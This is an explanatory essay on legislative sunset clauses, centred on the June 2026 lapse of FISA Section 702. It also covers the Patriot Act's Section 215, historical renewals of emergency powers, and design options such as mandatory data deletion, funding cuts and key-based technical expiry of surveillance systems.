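In the United States, opponents need far fewer votes to let a law expire than to repeal it. If the president vetoes a repeal, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Opponents can block a renewal with half the votes in one house, or with 41 of the 100 senators, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. On 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 198 against extending Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the law lapsed the next day. Repealing it over a veto would have taken 278 of those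 416 votes and two-thirds of the Senate.

### What Section 702 permits

For most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, the government must persuade a special court, the FISA Court, that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removed that step for foreigners abroad who use American communications companies. The court approves general procedures, set out in a "certification", for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves, and they had 349,823 in 2025.

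The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), an explainer from a legal policy institute that wants tighter limits, points out that a target need not be suspected of anything. Agencies could target a journalist in London for her sources in the British government, and would then also collect her American friends' messages to her. The FBI and other agencies need no warrant to search the collected messages for those of a particular American.

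The Section 702 power grew out of a surveillance programme that the Bush administration ran outside FISA after the September 2001 attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that the programme became public in 2005 and that Congress replaced it two years later with a temporary law. Every later version of the law has also had an end date.

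| Enacted | End date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | February 2008 | Temporary law, which lapsed |
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created Section 702 |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None of substance |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Rules for searching Americans' data |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None; part of the yearly defence bill |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter FBI search rules, wider collection |
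| April 2026 (twice) | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | None |

In 2017 the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence asked Congress to renew the law "in clean and permanent form" (*Letter by Attorney General Sessions and Director of National Intelligence Coats*), but Congress kept the sunset clause.

The deadlines produced reforms. In 2018 Congress made the FBI get a warrant for a small class of searches in criminal cases, and in 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But the 2024 law also let the agencies collect information on drug trafficking, and it widened the range of companies they can compel to help. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, called that range "dizzying" in testimony to Congress. Supporters of surveillance can also use deadlines to bargain, and they did well in 2024 because few legislators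 were willing to let the law expire.

The 2018 warrant rule had little effect. According to the Brennan Center, over the next six years the FBI carried out dozens of searches that required a warrant and never got one.

### The lapse of June 2026

In spring 2026 Congress passed two short extensions while it argued over a longer one. The House passed the second by [261 votes to 111]. By early June, according to Cotton and Grassley (2026), the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees had a three-year compromise that they believed would win nearly 70 Senate votes.

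President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, describes Pulte as known for using his post and his large social media audience to attack the president's perceived foes. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pointed out that Pulte could in theory search for Americans' information. "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old," he said, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

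Pulte was one obstacle to the extension. Another was that nineteen House Republicans voted against it, some of them over privacy. In *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, Laperruque (2026) blames congressional leaders for refusing to allow votes on amendments.

Legislators who had trusted earlier officials with this power had declined to renew it for one they distrusted, which is roughly the purpose of a sunset clause. But the lapse did not keep the power from Pulte. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive already in force continues until it expires. The FISA Court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Collection could therefore continue for nine months after the law ended,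 and Trump wanted Pulte in the job from 19 June "for a short while".

Himes warned that this arrangement was untested in court. That was true of the current wording, but the FISA Court had ruled on a similar clause in 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply after the temporary law expired. The court ordered Yahoo to comply, and Congress later strengthened the clause. Companies now risk a fine of at least $250,000 a day if they refuse and keep their protection from lawsuits if they comply.

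Congress also had to vote without a public account of how the agencies were using the power. In April two senior senators asked the administration to publish the March court order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. Baratta (2026) reported in September that the administration had missed a legal deadline for releasing a FISA Court opinion (*Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*).

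### The agencies' case against lapses

The government says that information from Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) collects examples from officials and the press, including a planned attack on a 2024 Taylor Swift concert in Austria that the programme helped stop. The agencies choose which successes to disclose, so outsiders cannot easily judge how typical these examples are. Even so, the Brennan Center accepts that watching foreign targets has produced key information on cyberattacks, spying and fentanyl trafficking.

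In a 2024 letter, the Department of Justice told Congress that court certifications were no substitute for renewing the law on time and that any lapse would bring "tremendous uncertainty and risk". The main fear was that companies would stop handing over messages while they argued in court. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the 2026 lapse was not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero. Goitein expected the court to deal quickly with any company that refused. Her view looks right so far, since collection had not stopped by early December.

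The agencies' argument will become much stronger if Congress has still not acted when the certifications run out on 17 March 2027. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target. Covering as many targets as it had in 2025 would require about 960 applications a day. Many of those targets would not qualify, because the government could not show that they were probably agents of a foreign power.

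### The defence bill and the warrant dispute

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both houses from January, and some supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before then. Himes, who is in line to chair his committee, expects "a very different 702" to emerge if Congress waits until early 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, also wants a renewal this year, but Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime advocate of reform, opposes one without major changes (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

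Republican Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing this, and Guariglia (2026) also objects to it for EFF in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. A sunset is supposed to make lawmakers vote on the power itself, but if the renewal is part of the defence bill, they can reject it only by also voting against the military's budget.

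In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702 of FISA. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports no decision since.

Reformers mainly want the agencies to get a court order before reading Americans' messages. EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) lists three bills that would renew the law with such a rule. The proposals make exceptions for emergencies, for people who consent and for tracing the targets of cyberattacks. Officials could also check, without an order, whether the data contained anything about a person. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House by one vote in 2024.

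The CIA says a warrant rule would stop officials from using lawfully collected information to identify threats. Supporters of the present system add that the FBI has improved. It reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. The Brennan Center replies that the recent figures are incomplete because FBI staff also used a search tool that did not count their searches. FBI agents had earlier searched improperly for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a political campaign, whom a successor regime might also want to find.

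Lawmakers' positions also shift with the presidency. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the warrant amendment in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. This year he said it was "a whole different context today", as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). He credited the 2024 reforms, and that explanation may be sincere, but his own party now also holds the White House.

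### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the FISA Court for orders to obtain business records and other items relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation. The NSA relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, including those covered by the Verizon order that Edward Snowden leaked. Section 215 lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. The sunset deadline gave reformers an opportunity to win that ban, though they probably needed Snowden's leak as well.

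Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate had passed different versions of a renewal by mid-May, but Trump threatened a veto and the two houses never agreed on a final text. The FBI went back to a narrower law from before 2001, which covered only transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental companies.

Congress had made an exception, with no end date, for investigations that began before the deadline and for offences committed before it. The FBI can keep an investigation of a terrorist group open for many years and add new suspects to it, so the old power could survive in such cases long after it expired. Section 702's exception is much tighter because no certification lasts more than a year.

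The NSA shut down its phone records programme in 2019, before the programme's legal basis expired, because it had decided that the results did not justify the trouble. The previous year, the agency had begun deleting all the call records it had collected since 2015, after phone companies sent it some that it had no right to receive.

### What is left when the power ends

A sunset clause ends a legal power, but the equipment, data and staff remain. If Section 702's certifications run out in March 2027, the NSA will still have its computers and analysts. The agencies may generally keep unreviewed messages for about five years, and the repeal of Section 702 does not require them to delete anything. A government that restored the power in 2028 could resume collection quickly, with much of the old data still on its servers.

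The agencies would lose the power to compel American companies to hand over messages. Cotton and Grassley asked the White House to prepare an executive order to lawfully fill the gap, if necessary. Laperruque argues that an order forcing companies to help would be unconstitutional, and he doubts they would obey it.

When a power to compel companies to help with surveillance expires, the surveillance stops only if the companies refuse to help without it. There is some reason to worry that they won't refuse, because after 2001 phone companies helped the Bush administration collect communications without the court orders that FISA required, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits over it. Agencies can also buy some personal data from brokers without any power to compel disclosure.

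A government that owns the cameras and servers does not need outsiders' cooperation to use them. If a city's legal power to use face recognition expired, the city would have to rely on its own police to stop using it.

### Sunset clauses during a capture

An occupier or a junta can ignore a sunset clause, like any other part of the old law. An elected leader with a loyal legislature can have the power renewed. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then the Reichstag consisted almost entirely of Nazis, who renewed the act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

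More frequent deadlines would not have helped much. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's government took emergency powers that parliament had to renew every three months. Parliament renewed them seven times, and when the emergency ended in 2018, it passed a law that kept several of them for another three years.

Sunset clauses can work while an elected leader controls the executive but not yet the legislature. Opponents then need to hold only one house, as in June 2026, and the president cannot veto a failure to renew the law. Whether the deadline comes in time depends partly on luck. If a leader takes office at a random point in the law's term, the next deadline is on average one year away for a two-year term and three years away for a six-year term. A certification like Section 702's can add as much as another year.

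A leader who expects to lose the next election can also renew surveillance powers early, before the new legislators take their seats. Supporters of a renewal in late 2026 include Democrats who don't want to help anyone seize power, but a leader who wanted to seize power could push a renewal through in the same weeks.

### Tying expiry to deletion, money or keys

Lawmakers could also require an agency to destroy its data when a surveillance power expires. A later government that revived the power would then have less data to start with, but a court might suspend the deletion, as a judge did with New York's identity documents.

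Cutting off funding is an older method. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, because its framers feared a standing army under the control of one person. Officials who spend money without Congress's approval can face prosecution. But officials can move money more easily than they can move a database. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search many databases for signs of terrorism, and parts of the research continued under other names with classified funding.

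Designers could also build a system that stops working unless someone outside the agency renews it. Suppose a camera network needs a new digital key every month, and three of five independent keyholders must approve each one. Without a new key, the software can no longer match faces or open the archive. A successor regime would have to win over three keyholders or rebuild the system.

Such a system could also fail by accident. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, a monthly renewal fails 0.86% of the time. Over ten years, or 120 renewals, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9914^120, or about 64%. A grace period with one more attempt cuts this to about 1%, provided the same keyholders are not still missing. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day. A police system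 could lapse in the same way during an attack, and an enemy might try to cause the lapse.

Engineers who control the hardware may be able to remove the expiry check or set back the clock. Technical expiry is therefore more secure if an essential part of the system runs somewhere the regime cannot reach, such as on servers abroad. Hosting it abroad would give a foreign government some power over the country's police, which many legislatures would reasonably refuse.

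Lawmakers find it harder to let a surveillance power expire when the effects are harsher. In June 2026 they had good reason to think that collection would continue until March, as the Brennan Center had told them. Fewer would probably have voted against the extension if collection had been due to stop at midnight, while the United States was hosting the World Cup. A staged expiry might be easier to accept. Agencies could lose the power to search for their own citizens' data on the first day, to add new targets after three months and to collect any data after six, and then have to delete what they had stored.
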